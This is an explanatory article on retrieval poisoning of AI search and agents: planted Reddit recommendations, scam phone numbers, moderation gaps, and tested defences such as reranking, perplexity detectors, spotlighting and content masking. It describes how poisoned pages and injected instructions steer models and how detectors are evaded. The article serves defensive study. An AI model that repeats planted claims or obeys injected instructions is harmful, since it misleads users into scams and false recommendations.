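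Retrieval is a much more likely explanation than training. The OECD entry is dated 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, and a new model normally takes far longer to train and release. The answer also cited a web page. According to RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, a Russian-language news report, the page was on the site of WKNA News, which looks like a local television station in West Virginia but publishes AI-generated fake news and has used screenshots from r/poisonai. The answer also cited a real ABC News story about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which mentioned neither Trump nor Vance.

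DuckDuckGo admitted that pranksters had fooled its search summary and soon said it had fixed the problem. RTVI notes that the company's chatbot runs on models from other developers, which DuckDuckGo can't retrain. Asking those models the same question with search turned off would have been a simple way to check whether the answer came from training data, but none of these reports mentions anyone trying it. The group's posts could still end up in the training data of later models.

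Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire. The satire is obvious to anyone who visits the subreddit, but the page that DuckDuckGo cited presented the story as local news.

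## Why moderation misses planted content

Moderators find it much harder to recognise a planted comment when it reads like a customer's honest recommendation than when it is a joke on r/poisonai. An AI system may repeat the comment before they spot it.

Suppose an account posing as a former customer of Norvane, a fictional internet provider, comments on a year-old Reddit thread. Its two-sentence comment recommends Velorn, a fictional firm that cancels people's contracts for a fee. Several organizations could stop the comment from reaching an AI answer, but each has only part of the evidence.

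| Stage | Who could act | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | Reddit and the subreddit's moderators | The comment and the account's history | Whether Velorn paid for it |
| Indexed | The search engine | The page and its ranking | Who controls the account |
| Retrieved | The AI company | The search, the text it returned and the answer | Whether the customer is real |
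| Reported | A reader, Norvane or a rival of Velorn | The comment or an AI answer | How many other answers used it |
| Removed | The moderators or Reddit | The thread without the comment | Copies outside Reddit |
| Left in copies | The search engine, AI company or archive | Its own stored copy | That the original has gone, until it checks again |

Timing matters as much as the decision to remove the comment. If the account posts on Monday and a moderator deletes the comment on Thursday, it spends three days on Reddit. But if a crawler copies the thread on Wednesday and doesn't return until the following Wednesday, the comment stays in the search index for seven days. If the moderator had deleted it on Tuesday, the crawler would never have copied it. Moderators don't know when the crawler will visit, so they can't tell which deletions are urgent.

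Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long planted text stays online, but they expect that attackers will have to repost it in strictly moderated communities and that it will last longer on niche forums and personal blogs. Even a comment that stays online for years can stop reaching AI systems if its page drops in the search results.

A researcher would have difficulty measuring how long planted comments stay up, even with access to Reddit's records. They could average the time from posting to removal for the comments that moderators caught, but this would leave out the comments that nobody caught, which stay up longest.

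### One recommendation looks like any other

Reddit's staff enforce a sitewide content policy, while the users who moderate each subreddit set and enforce their own rules, as Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)* explains. Reddit bans spam everywhere on the site. It has no blanket policy on AI-written content, according to Tech Brew, though many subreddits ban it or require users to disclose it. The comment about Velorn doesn't appear to break any of these rules, since it is short and on topic, and a person may have written it.

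The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*, published in August 2026, describes a typical example. Someone asked a skincare subreddit about an acne spray, and another account replied that it hadn't tried that one but liked a similar spray from Honeydew Labs. The reply mentioned the spray's concentration and its acceptance by the National Eczema Association, and it resembled what plenty of real skincare enthusiasts write.

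The account was exposed because it had praised the same spray in threads about unrelated products and in other skincare subreddits. A member of r/SkincareAddiction warned the others, and a moderator took action against the account and set up a filter that holds any post mentioning Honeydew Labs for review. Neither the company nor the account's owner answered The Verge's questions, so it is unclear whether the company, a marketing firm or somebody else was responsible for the posts.

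Moderators often have to judge an account's history because a comment alone doesn't contain enough evidence. A marketer who gives each account a believable history and then uses it for only one comment leaves much less of a pattern to find.

Marketers may also no longer need the details that used to expose them. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that moderators once looked for overly glowing reviews, links with tracking tags, and before-and-after pictures copied from a product listing. Some search specialists now think that merely mentioning a brand is enough to influence a chatbot. If they are right, marketers can leave out the link, and filters that look for suspicious links won't catch the post.

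Newer promotions often begin with a question like one a person would ask a chatbot, such as how everyone keeps track of their skincare routine. Several replies then mention skincare apps. Others include a mild doubt, saying the writer expected a product to be harsh but found it gentle. Readers might well trust that more than unqualified praise.

Stricter moderation has a cost, because most people who recommend products are sincere. Reddit told The Verge that about 40% of discussions on the site are commercial in nature. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 product recommendations are planted, and that a moderator catches 80% of those while wrongly removing 5% of the honest ones:

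planted comments removed: 20 × 0.80 = 16

honest comments removed: 980 × 0.05 = 49

About three-quarters of the removed comments would be honest, even though the moderator is right about 95% of the time. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever honest comments greatly outnumber planted ones. In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs quotes a moderator of r/biohackers, the subreddit that restricted discussion of peptides, saying "the over-moderation risk is very real". Moderators there rely largely on recognising patterns and don't want to punish people who mean no harm.

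### The intended reader doesn't complain

Reddit relies heavily on its users to remove content that breaks its rules, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). This works well for spam that annoys people, but hardly anyone would be annoyed enough to report two polite sentences about Velorn. A language model that reads them has no routine way to alert the subreddit's moderators.

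The person who receives the AI answer may never open the thread. If Velorn turns out to be useless, that customer might complain to Velorn, to a bank or to the AI company. The subreddit's moderators would hear about it only if someone traced the recommendation back to the comment.

Readers do report some campaigns. Members of r/loseit, a weight-loss subreddit, regularly report suspected advertisements, and a user of r/BuyItForLife, where people recommend durable products, warned that advertising bots were targeting the subreddit to influence Google and AI search. But these are active communities with suspicious members, who mostly see current discussions. A comment at the bottom of an old thread probably gets fewer reports, though this is inferred from how reporting works, not measured.

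Reddit's way of measuring spam may also miss the harm. In July 2026, the company said it was blocking 23 million spam views and catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. If the two figures describe the same material, Reddit prevents roughly 920 views for each item it catches. Counting views is a sensible way to measure how much spam people see, but a comment that only five people read in a month could contribute to a thousand AI answers, because a search engine can reuse one stored copy for any number of searches.

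### Old threads, descriptions and uploads

An old thread suits an attacker because it may already rank well in search results and because moderators and regular members have mostly moved on to newer posts. The rules against self-promotion on r/FoodNYC, a subreddit about eating in New York, specifically mention brands that target and comment on old posts. That suggests its moderators have dealt with this, though the rule only helps if somebody notices the new comment.

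Reddit lets moderators close posts to new comments after six months. That would block the comment about Velorn, but it would also stop an honest user from warning that a phone number in the thread had changed. Moderators could instead hold new comments on old threads for review, if they have time to read them.

Even fewer people look after video descriptions. On YouTube, a channel's owner writes and edits the description, so no independent volunteer can delete a scammer's phone number from it. Viewers see only the first lines unless they expand the text. YouTube can remove the video, but a person or an automated system has to notice the description first.

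Universities and government agencies usually have no moderators for uploaded files. Their staff may treat a complaint form as correspondence and a shared drive as storage, without thinking of either as a place where strangers can publish. A university may review its home page carefully but never check which files its upload forms have made public. Visitors can't be relied on to report these files, because they may be unable to reach them by browsing the site.

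Free web hosts generally let customers publish pages without anyone reading them first. Cloudflare, which runs pages.dev, takes complaints through an online abuse form. If a scammer uses a company's name, the company therefore has to find the page, explain why it is false and wait for a decision, while the scammer can put up another copy in minutes. Reading every new page in advance would prevent some fraud, but it would make a free service slow and expensive for its many honest users.

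### Copies on several platforms

A large campaign can look trivial to each site involved. In the campaign that ZeroFox described, a university's staff would have seen some odd files, Goodreads' staff would have seen quotations that weren't from books, and Pastebin's staff a list of web addresses. The staff at each site could delete their part without knowing about the others.

Reddit looks for coordinated manipulation across accounts and conversations, which should help when one marketer uses 50 Reddit accounts. This helps much less when the marketer posts once each on Reddit, Quora, Medium and a small forum, because there is no related activity on Reddit to connect to the single comment there.

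Search engines and AI companies are better placed to notice such campaigns because they collect pages from many sites. A search engine could compare every page that gives a phone number for Norvane and find that those with the wrong number all appeared in the same week. The impersonated company can also help, since it knows immediately that the number is false. ZeroFox recommends that companies monitor Pastebin for lists of suspicious addresses, because one list can lead them to many of the pages.

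A product recommendation is harder to trace this way than a phone number. Copies of a scam page must contain the scammer's number, but a marketer can describe Velorn in different words each time, and honest customers also mention it by name.

### What volunteers can and can't catch

The volunteers who run subreddits vary in how much time they have and how strict they want to be. In a 2024 study of misinformation on Reddit, Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that "highly institutionalised" communities moderated themselves significantly more than others. Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study says that other communities consistently upvoted low-credibility content. Votes in those communities would move planted comments up the thread.

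The study covered misinformation, so it doesn't show how often communities catch disguised advertising. But it suggests that a Reddit-wide average would be of little use for judging a particular thread. An attacker can pick the community with the weakest moderation among those whose threads on the subject still rank well.

Some companies avoid independent moderators by creating their own subreddits, where their staff decide which posts to keep. An AI system that receives only a few sentences and a Reddit address might not recognise that the company runs the subreddit, though a person who visits it may.

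404 Media reports that Wikipedia's volunteer editors have noticed a flood of promotional content from brands that want to influence AI answers. Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on editors to check them afterwards, but careful falsehoods can go unnoticed for years. In the Zhemao hoaxes, a single editor on Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history over more than a decade, and other editors didn't uncover them until 2022.

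News reports at the time credited the discovery to a novelist who became curious about an article on a silver mine while looking for material. Russian speakers then checked the references and found that some of the cited pages or editions didn't exist. The articles were long, detailed and footnoted, so they looked like the work of a careful contributor. Few readers of Chinese Wikipedia could have checked a Russian history book, and even fewer had a reason to.

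Zhemao was writing for human readers and had nothing to sell, and her case is so extreme that we can infer little from it about how long a typical planted comment lasts. Still, it shows that a false article can survive on a well-run site if it looks respectable and no one with the right knowledge examines it. Wikipedia requires references, so the people investigating her had something to check. A Reddit user who claims a good experience with Velorn gives no reference, so a moderator may have nothing to check.

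### What subreddits changed in 2026

In May 2026, r/biohackers restricted where people can discuss peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Moderators can watch one weekly thread more closely than dozens of separate posts, and a seller can no longer start a thread designed to rank for one narrow question. But honest members can't start separate threads on these topics either, including ones where people might have warned each other about a dangerous supplier.

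Other subreddits filter brand names. The moderators of r/loseit keep a list of companies they believe advertise secretly, and software removes posts that mention those companies. The moderators have found suspicious posts about food-scanning apps, body scales and providers of weight-loss drugs. Dan, a moderator who gave The Verge only his first name, says marketers tend to use a product's exact name and pack in keywords, whereas an ordinary person who has bought a smartwatch may not bother to mention the brand.

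r/SkincareAddiction has a similar filter. Adivi learned of a marketing agency that claimed to have "hijacked" the subreddit to promote a little-known Korean beauty brand and rank on Google. She removed the thread and added the brand to the list. The moderators found out in this case because of the agency's own advertising, which quieter competitors would not provide.

A name filter takes little effort and works immediately on every new post, but it only covers brands that moderators already suspect. It also gives a dishonest company a way to hurt a competitor. If Velorn posted clumsy praise for a rival from a dozen fake accounts, moderators might block the rival's name and remove its real customers' recommendations. Moderators can rarely prove who paid for a post, so they can't rule out this kind of sabotage.

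Smaller companies already bear some of the harm. Adivi said that lesser-known brands often behave worst and that she has become more suspicious of small brands, although she would like more of them to succeed. If moderators remove a few genuine mentions, an established brand with thousands of them loses little, but a new brand may have no others.

r/indieheads, a subreddit for independent music, tried to give companies an honest alternative. Its moderators found four accounts in one week that they believed secretly belonged to record labels. The accounts discussed only their own labels' artists, and one was looking forward to ordering a record on "Coral Green vinyl", a phrase that sounded to a moderator like marketing copy. The moderators contacted one of the labels and then set up a system that lets labels post under a verified identity. Dozens have signed up.

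It is unclear whether the record labels wanted to influence AI systems or just reach fans. Either way, verification lets human readers see that a label is promoting its own artist. An AI system may never receive the verification marker, so the subreddit could also ask companies to state their connection in the comment itself.

### Reddit's figures

Reddit's new systems look for suspicious behaviour from the moment someone creates an account. The company said in July 2026 that it was also using large language models to find "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior and artificial hype". It combines these systems with human review and gives moderators tools that flag likely spam accounts. Reddit wouldn't tell The Verge which signals it uses, because spammers could then avoid them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it also means outsiders can't test how well the systems work.

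Moderation software is probably best at stopping cheap automated campaigns. It has less to detect when a company pays a real person to recommend something from an ordinary account.

Reddit says that users' exposure to spam has fallen by 20%, but reports differ on the period used for comparison. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months, while Social Media Today and Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* describe a fall from the year before.

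Reddit can count only the spam it eventually identifies. If marketers switch from obvious advertisements to comments that Reddit can't distinguish from honest ones, measured exposure to spam will fall even if the amount of planted text stays the same. Reddit could get a better estimate by having trained reviewers investigate a random sample of product recommendations, including those nobody has reported.

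Reddit's larger totals don't resolve this. In one transparency report, Reddit counted 154,198,211 posts and comments that moderators or staff had removed or that users had deleted themselves, so the total mixes spam that moderators caught with ordinary deletions. Spam made up 54% of removals by Reddit's staff across all types of content. Reddit's own systems also raised 86.4% of the reports and flags on posts and comments that led to a staff review, before any user had complained. The staff therefore don't depend mainly on complaints, but the percentage leaves out everything that neither the software nor a user noticed.

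Yelp's software moves reviews it classifies as unreliable to a separate list and leaves them out of a business's star rating. YouTube bans scams and misleading descriptions and lets viewers report videos. Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, but dishonest agencies can ignore the rule. Discord, a chat service, uses machine learning and human reviewers to find spam and coordinated abuse, according to Kumari. These measures can remove some planted text, but they don't show an AI company whether its systems have already used it.

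### What the law requires

Fake endorsements can be illegal even when they don't break a forum's rules. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist or who never used the product. The rule covers fake Yelp reviews. A Reddit comment that Velorn wrote in the voice of an invented customer would probably count as a testimonial. The commission's separate guidance on endorsements also covers real customers, who should disclose any payment that readers wouldn't expect.

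These rules apply mainly to the companies behind the posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users write and for removing objectionable material in good faith. Reddit is therefore largely free to delete the comment about Velorn, but usually faces no penalty under American law for missing it. It's less clear whether Section 230 would protect an AI company that repeated the claim, because the company's own system wrote the answer.

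In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives hosts a stronger reason to respond to complaints. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. Hosts must provide an easy way to report illegal material, but the EU can't impose a general duty to monitor what users post. EU consumer law also bans businesses from posing as consumers or commissioning false reviews.

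Both systems leave a gap for planted text that nobody reports. A European host usually has no duty to act until it learns about a particular item, and few readers would report two friendly sentences in an old thread. Regulators can still pursue the company that commissioned the text, but they have to prove the connection. That would be easier with marketing agencies that sell these services openly under their own names than with scammers who use false identities and may be in another country.

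## What AI services can filter, and what it costs

An AI company can act against a planted comment before the forum deletes it, because the company decides which pages its system retrieves, how much of their text reaches the model, and what the system may do afterwards. But most filters also remove legitimate text or make answers less useful, so anyone judging a defence needs to know the extent of these drawbacks as well as how much planted text it stops.

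### Keeping spam out of the search results

Search companies can act against planted content before an AI system retrieves it. Google's ban on manipulating AI answers also covers its own sites, including one where spam supplied AI Mode with a false Expedia number. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates the ban's wording to 15 May 2026 and reports that it introduced no new rules. It clarified that Google's existing bans, such as the one on hidden text, also apply to AI answers.

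The ban is only useful if Google can find the pages that break it. Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, reports on an October interview about tactics such as publishing ranked lists to do well in AI search. Mueller advised against low-effort tactics because Google's systems would eventually catch up. That may deter a company that wants to rank well for years, but it is less of a threat to a scammer who expects to abandon a phone number within weeks.

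### Leaving out user-generated sites

An AI company can avoid planted Reddit comments by not retrieving anything from Reddit. To test how this kind of blocking affects report quality, Zhang and colleagues ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without access to the eight platforms in their count of user-generated content. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth.

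| Average per question | UGC allowed | UGC blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

According to the study's abstract, blocking UGC degrades the reports. A loss of 0.04 points is weak support for that claim, especially without a margin of error. The researchers argue that the quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and that the diversity measure misses some of what distinguishes community posts, such as first-person anecdotes.

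The researchers may well be right that leaving out forum posts makes a report less useful. A report on cancelling Xfinity could lose its only account from someone who had done it and still read just as smoothly. But if the measures can't detect that loss, the experiment doesn't show that it happened, and the claim depends on the researchers' judgement that forum advice is valuable. They could test it by asking people who had recently cancelled the service to compare the reports with and without forum posts, or by counting the useful facts that only forum users had supplied.

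Filtering out user-generated content would probably hurt some systems more than others. OmniThink reads the fewest pages, so it would have fewer other sources to use. OpenAI's research agent hardly ever cites user-generated content, which suggests that a commercial product can work with very little of it.

The blocklist would also let through Comcast's customer forum, scammers' pages on free web hosts, and the PDFs planted on university and government sites, because none of those sites are on it. Co-STORM didn't replace the blocked pages, so each remaining page made up a larger share of its input. A false page on a hacked university site could therefore have slightly more influence than it would without the blocklist.

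A company could instead block user-generated content only for questions where a wrong answer is likely to cause harm, such as those about drug doses. Google placed a similar restriction on AI Overviews after the feature suggested adding glue to pizza.

### Putting trusted publishers first

A gentler option is to keep user-generated pages but rank them below other results. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* tested this on six AI models. The researchers saved ten search results, mainly in Chinese, for each of 225 products and replaced the leading real brand in the top three results with an invented one. They then put news organisations and brands' own websites first, shops next and user-generated pages last. The models named the invented brand in 42.1% of answers, down from 50.4%. Reordering removed about a sixth of the false recommendations and discarded no real ones.

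Reordering might work better against an attacker who can only post on forums. The researchers altered the top three results regardless of the type of site, and only about a third of those pages were user-generated. Reordering couldn't demote altered news pages and may have moved some up.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also gives more weight to reliable sources. Its defence assumes that an attacker can corrupt only a limited number of search results, and that results near the top are harder to corrupt. This is reasonable for a scammer with a new website, but a comment on a popular thread gets the thread's ranking. In the product searches of *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, the first result was user-generated content 52% of the time.

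### Screening text before the model reads it

Software can also examine each retrieved text for signs that somebody planted it. A common method uses perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. (The AI search company Perplexity has the same name, but the measure has nothing to do with it.) For each token, the model estimates how likely that token was to come next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave each token

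If the model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Ordinary sentences score fairly low and gibberish scores high. A filter that blocks high-perplexity text works against some older attacks, in which software searched for token strings that would manipulate a model and usually produced garbled text.

A filter that discards unpredictable text fails against a well-written recommendation. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 user-generated snippets containing planted text with 300 untouched snippets of similar length, and those with planted text were more predictable on average. Such a filter would therefore tend to discard real people's comments and keep the advertisements.

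The researchers scored three detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Perplexity scored 0.675, a measure of how highly the model ranked each word among likely next words scored 0.615, and Binoculars, a tool for detecting AI-written text, scored 0.650. Even these modest scores require treating fluent writing as suspicious, which would penalise careful writers. An attacker could probably evade detection by adding a few typing errors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted text, so the detectors might do even worse on advertisements written by people.

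Another option is to have a language model judge each snippet. This adds one model call per snippet:

| Extra model calls per question | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking UGC only | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Checking every page | 28.4 | 12.5 | 5.9 |

Checking only user-generated content would increase the number of calls by 7 to 11%, and checking everything would increase it by 33 to 61%. The narrower check would miss hacked official sites, as blocking does. Zhang and colleagues report these increases but not how often such a judge would be right. It would have only about 25 words to assess, so it would face the same difficulty as a forum moderator, and it wouldn't have the account's history.

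A small program trained to detect planted comments would be cheaper to run. But the researchers point out that nobody has a suitable collection of planted and honest comments to train it on, and that marketers would change their writing once it was in use.

Screening works much better on instructions than on false facts. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested screening on the stored notes that an AI agent consults in later tasks. The system caught 83% of indirect prompt injections but none of 360 fabricated facts. Those facts made up 1.2% of the notes and reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. In late 2025, the company Perplexity released a model that scans web pages for malicious instructions before a browser assistant acts on them. It targets attacks like the one Brave demonstrated on Comet, but a false phone number for Norvane, the invented internet provider, would contain no instruction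 for it to detect.

### Labelling who wrote what

An AI system could keep a visitor's comment but label it as such. Microsoft describes a related technique called spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request, for example by putting a special character between words. Preserving a page's structure may also help. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed hidden instructions less often when given HTML than when given plain text.

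Credibility labels seem to reduce the influence of false claims without removing it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites an experiment in which they cut one attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. Attacks still worked because the system could retrieve the labelled text and treat it as true. The same paper warns that researchers usually test defences against attackers who don't adapt. It cites a ranking filter that suppressed planted text until attackers changed about 1% of the characters, which restored most of their success.

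A system can also use labels to rank text. When *Utility Under Attack* gave less weight to notes from untrusted sources, the agent's accuracy recovered from 30% to 47.5%. The software's default setting raised it only to 31.7%, a difference that could easily be chance, so a company that turns on such a feature with its default setting may gain very little.

Giving untrusted text too little weight would also be a mistake. In one of the study's collections, about 94% of the notes labelled untrusted were harmless. The label is useful because it shows who could have written a text, but most people who post on forums aren't lying.

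### Warnings and better models

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful, but two studies from June 2026 had conflicting results on whether this helps. Chen and colleagues used a prompt based on advice from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. It told models to examine their sources, compare them and watch for injected instructions. With this prompt, the rate at which models endorsed planted products fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

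*One Polluted Page Is Enough* tested a prompt that told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources. Across 12 models, the rate of false recommendations rose by 10.5 percentage points. It rose by at least 30 points for Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that the other prompt had helped, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers think the warning made models consider a planted name they would otherwise have passed over. The request to look for agreement may also have helped the invented brand, because the top three results all promoted an invented product. But Chen and colleagues also asked for sources to be compared, so this can't be the whole explanation.

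The two studies tested different prompts, with different questions and languages. A company would have to test a warning on its own product, check how it affects honest answers, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. Luo and colleagues found that telling an agent to verify claims reduced the success of their made-up-standard attack but made the agent's research clearly less useful.

A company can also pay for a more resistant model, but more expensive models aren't reliably more resistant. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed planted products in 12.5% of their tests, while the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. They worry that people who use cheaper services will get less protection without being told. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, however, Sonnet 4.6 named the invented brand about half the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so roughly three times as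 often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

### Counting independent sources

An AI system could refuse to recommend a product until several sources support it. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* tested a filter that accepted a brand only if it appeared in at least four of the ten search results. The filter removed 90% of the false recommendations, but also an average of 63% of the real ones. The threshold suited the test, which altered only three pages, but an attacker who knew the rule could plant a fourth.

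The pages also have to be independent of one another, and the copies in a scam campaign are not. Chen and colleagues recommend tracing where claims come from and checking whether the sources share an origin.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested a copy detector on news reports. The detector treated a report as a copy if it added no new names or quotations. Without the detector, a language model acting as judge accepted 67% of false claims supported by reworded copies. With it, the rate fell to between 14% and 41%, depending on the test.

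The detector recognised most copies that a language model had reworded, but only 17% of articles that had naturally grown out of the same source. A scammer can also weaken it by inventing a new detail for each copy. And it has to be very accurate, because a single missed copy looks like a second source. Suppose that a scammer publishes one false page and nine copies, and that the detector has a 90% chance of recognising each copy:

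chance of missing at least one = 1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61

If the detector's mistakes are unrelated, the false claim would appear to have independent support about 61% of the time. The chance is lower if the detector tends to recognise either all the copies or none of them.

After the system finds the copies, it still has to use that information. In the study, a table showing where each report came from worked better than a written instruction for two of the three models, and neither worked for the third, phi4. On real articles, removing copies led one model to accept 10 percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

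Independent sources can still share a mistake, and a single source can be right, as when a new company's website is the only page that describes its product accurately. Requiring four independent sources would filter out Morrowen, the invented deodorant, but also any real deodorant launched the same week. For questions about such products, an AI system could name the product and say that the only information it found comes from the seller.

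Luo and colleagues tried a lighter measure, provenance tagging, which tracks where material came from. It didn't reduce the quality of the agent's research, but an attacker could get past it by spreading the bait across several sites.

### Checking the finished answer

A company's last chance to catch planted text is after the model has written its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether manipulated reports look unusual by comparing each report that named the invented product with the same agent's report on the same question without planted text. On a measure of overall meaning, where 1 means identical, these pairs averaged between 0.857 and 0.889, depending on the agent. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic were less alike, averaging 0.723 to 0.796. A more detailed comparison of the wording showed the same pattern.

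The manipulated reports resembled the clean ones because the attack added or changed very little. The agent also wrote the promotion in its own style, so the sentence about the invented product read like the rest of the report.

The comparison makes the manipulated reports look slightly more normal than they are. The reports in each clean pair answered different wordings of a question, or different questions on the same topic, so they were likely to differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer baseline. But a real service wouldn't have a clean version to compare with, and a score for a whole report is a poor way to detect one false name.

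Checking the names themselves is more effective but has greater drawbacks. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* tested a filter that accepted a brand only if the same model could have named it without searching. The filter removed 95% of the false recommendations and 68% of the real ones. It also defeats much of the purpose of searching, which is to find information the model doesn't already have.

### Taking phone numbers from the company

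A phone number is easier to check than a recommendation because it either belongs to the company or doesn't. Before showing an answer about Norvane, an AI system could convert disguised characters in each phone number into ordinary digits, then look for the number on Norvane's website or in a verified directory. If it found no match, it could remove the number and link to Norvane's contact page. It wouldn't matter how many forum posts and PDFs repeated the false number, or how convincing they were.

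The system would first have to know which website is Norvane's. A plausible address wouldn't be enough, since scammers have used names such as "official-klm-guide". A directory of companies' websites would solve this for airlines and banks, but many small businesses have only a social media page or a listing that somebody else wrote. The directory would also need protection from false edits, as Mike Blumenthal's test of Google's business listings showed.

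Some companies don't publish a phone number. An AI service should then say so, although a stranded passenger may respond by searching somewhere less careful. A strict rule would also remove some genuine numbers, such as a regional line that appears only in a letter to customers. That loss seems acceptable when the alternative may be giving out a scammer's number. Someone could test the rule by running Seer Interactive's 178 questions with and without it, then counting the wrong numbers it stopped and the right ones it removed.

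Google says it already does something similar. Its press office, quoted in Russian in ITZine's *Google вывел мошеннические номера в результатах поиска*, said its anti-spam protections keep scams out of AI Overviews and show official support numbers where possible. According to ABP Live, Google also told Wired that its systems were "highly effective" against scams, but it advises users to double-check phone numbers. Neither article gives a figure to support Google's claims. Security Boulevard reports that Lily Ray calls the small disclaimer beneath AI Overviews insufficient.

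### Limiting what an agent can do

If an AI agent can send email or spend money, its developer can limit the damage from planted content by keeping text posted by a site's visitors away from the model that controls those actions. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) treats part of a page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. The time of a post counts as user-generated because the user chose when to post, but the word "created" that the site prints beside it does not.

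Before an agent uses a site, another model writes rules for finding the parts of its pages that visitors can edit. This model receives the page's layout with placeholders instead of text, so a hidden instruction can't influence the rules. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also uses a model to mark these parts. It then prompts the model to look for any it missed, and to mark only the smallest pieces so that the site's own buttons stay visible.

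In principle, the agent can't obey an instruction it never reads. This protection fails if the filtering rules miss even one comment box, and it works only for tasks that don't require reading what visitors wrote. An agent could renew a Norvane contract without seeing the reviews, but it couldn't summarise them. The developer could have a separate model, with no access to email or payments, write the summary.

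AI services can also require the user's approval before an agent acts. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent in July 2025, it said the agent would request permission before doing anything with real consequences, such as making a purchase. This gives the user a chance to stop a hijacked agent, as long as the request makes clear what the agent is about to do and the user reads it. It doesn't protect someone who asks a chatbot for Norvane's phone number, because that person dials the number themselves.
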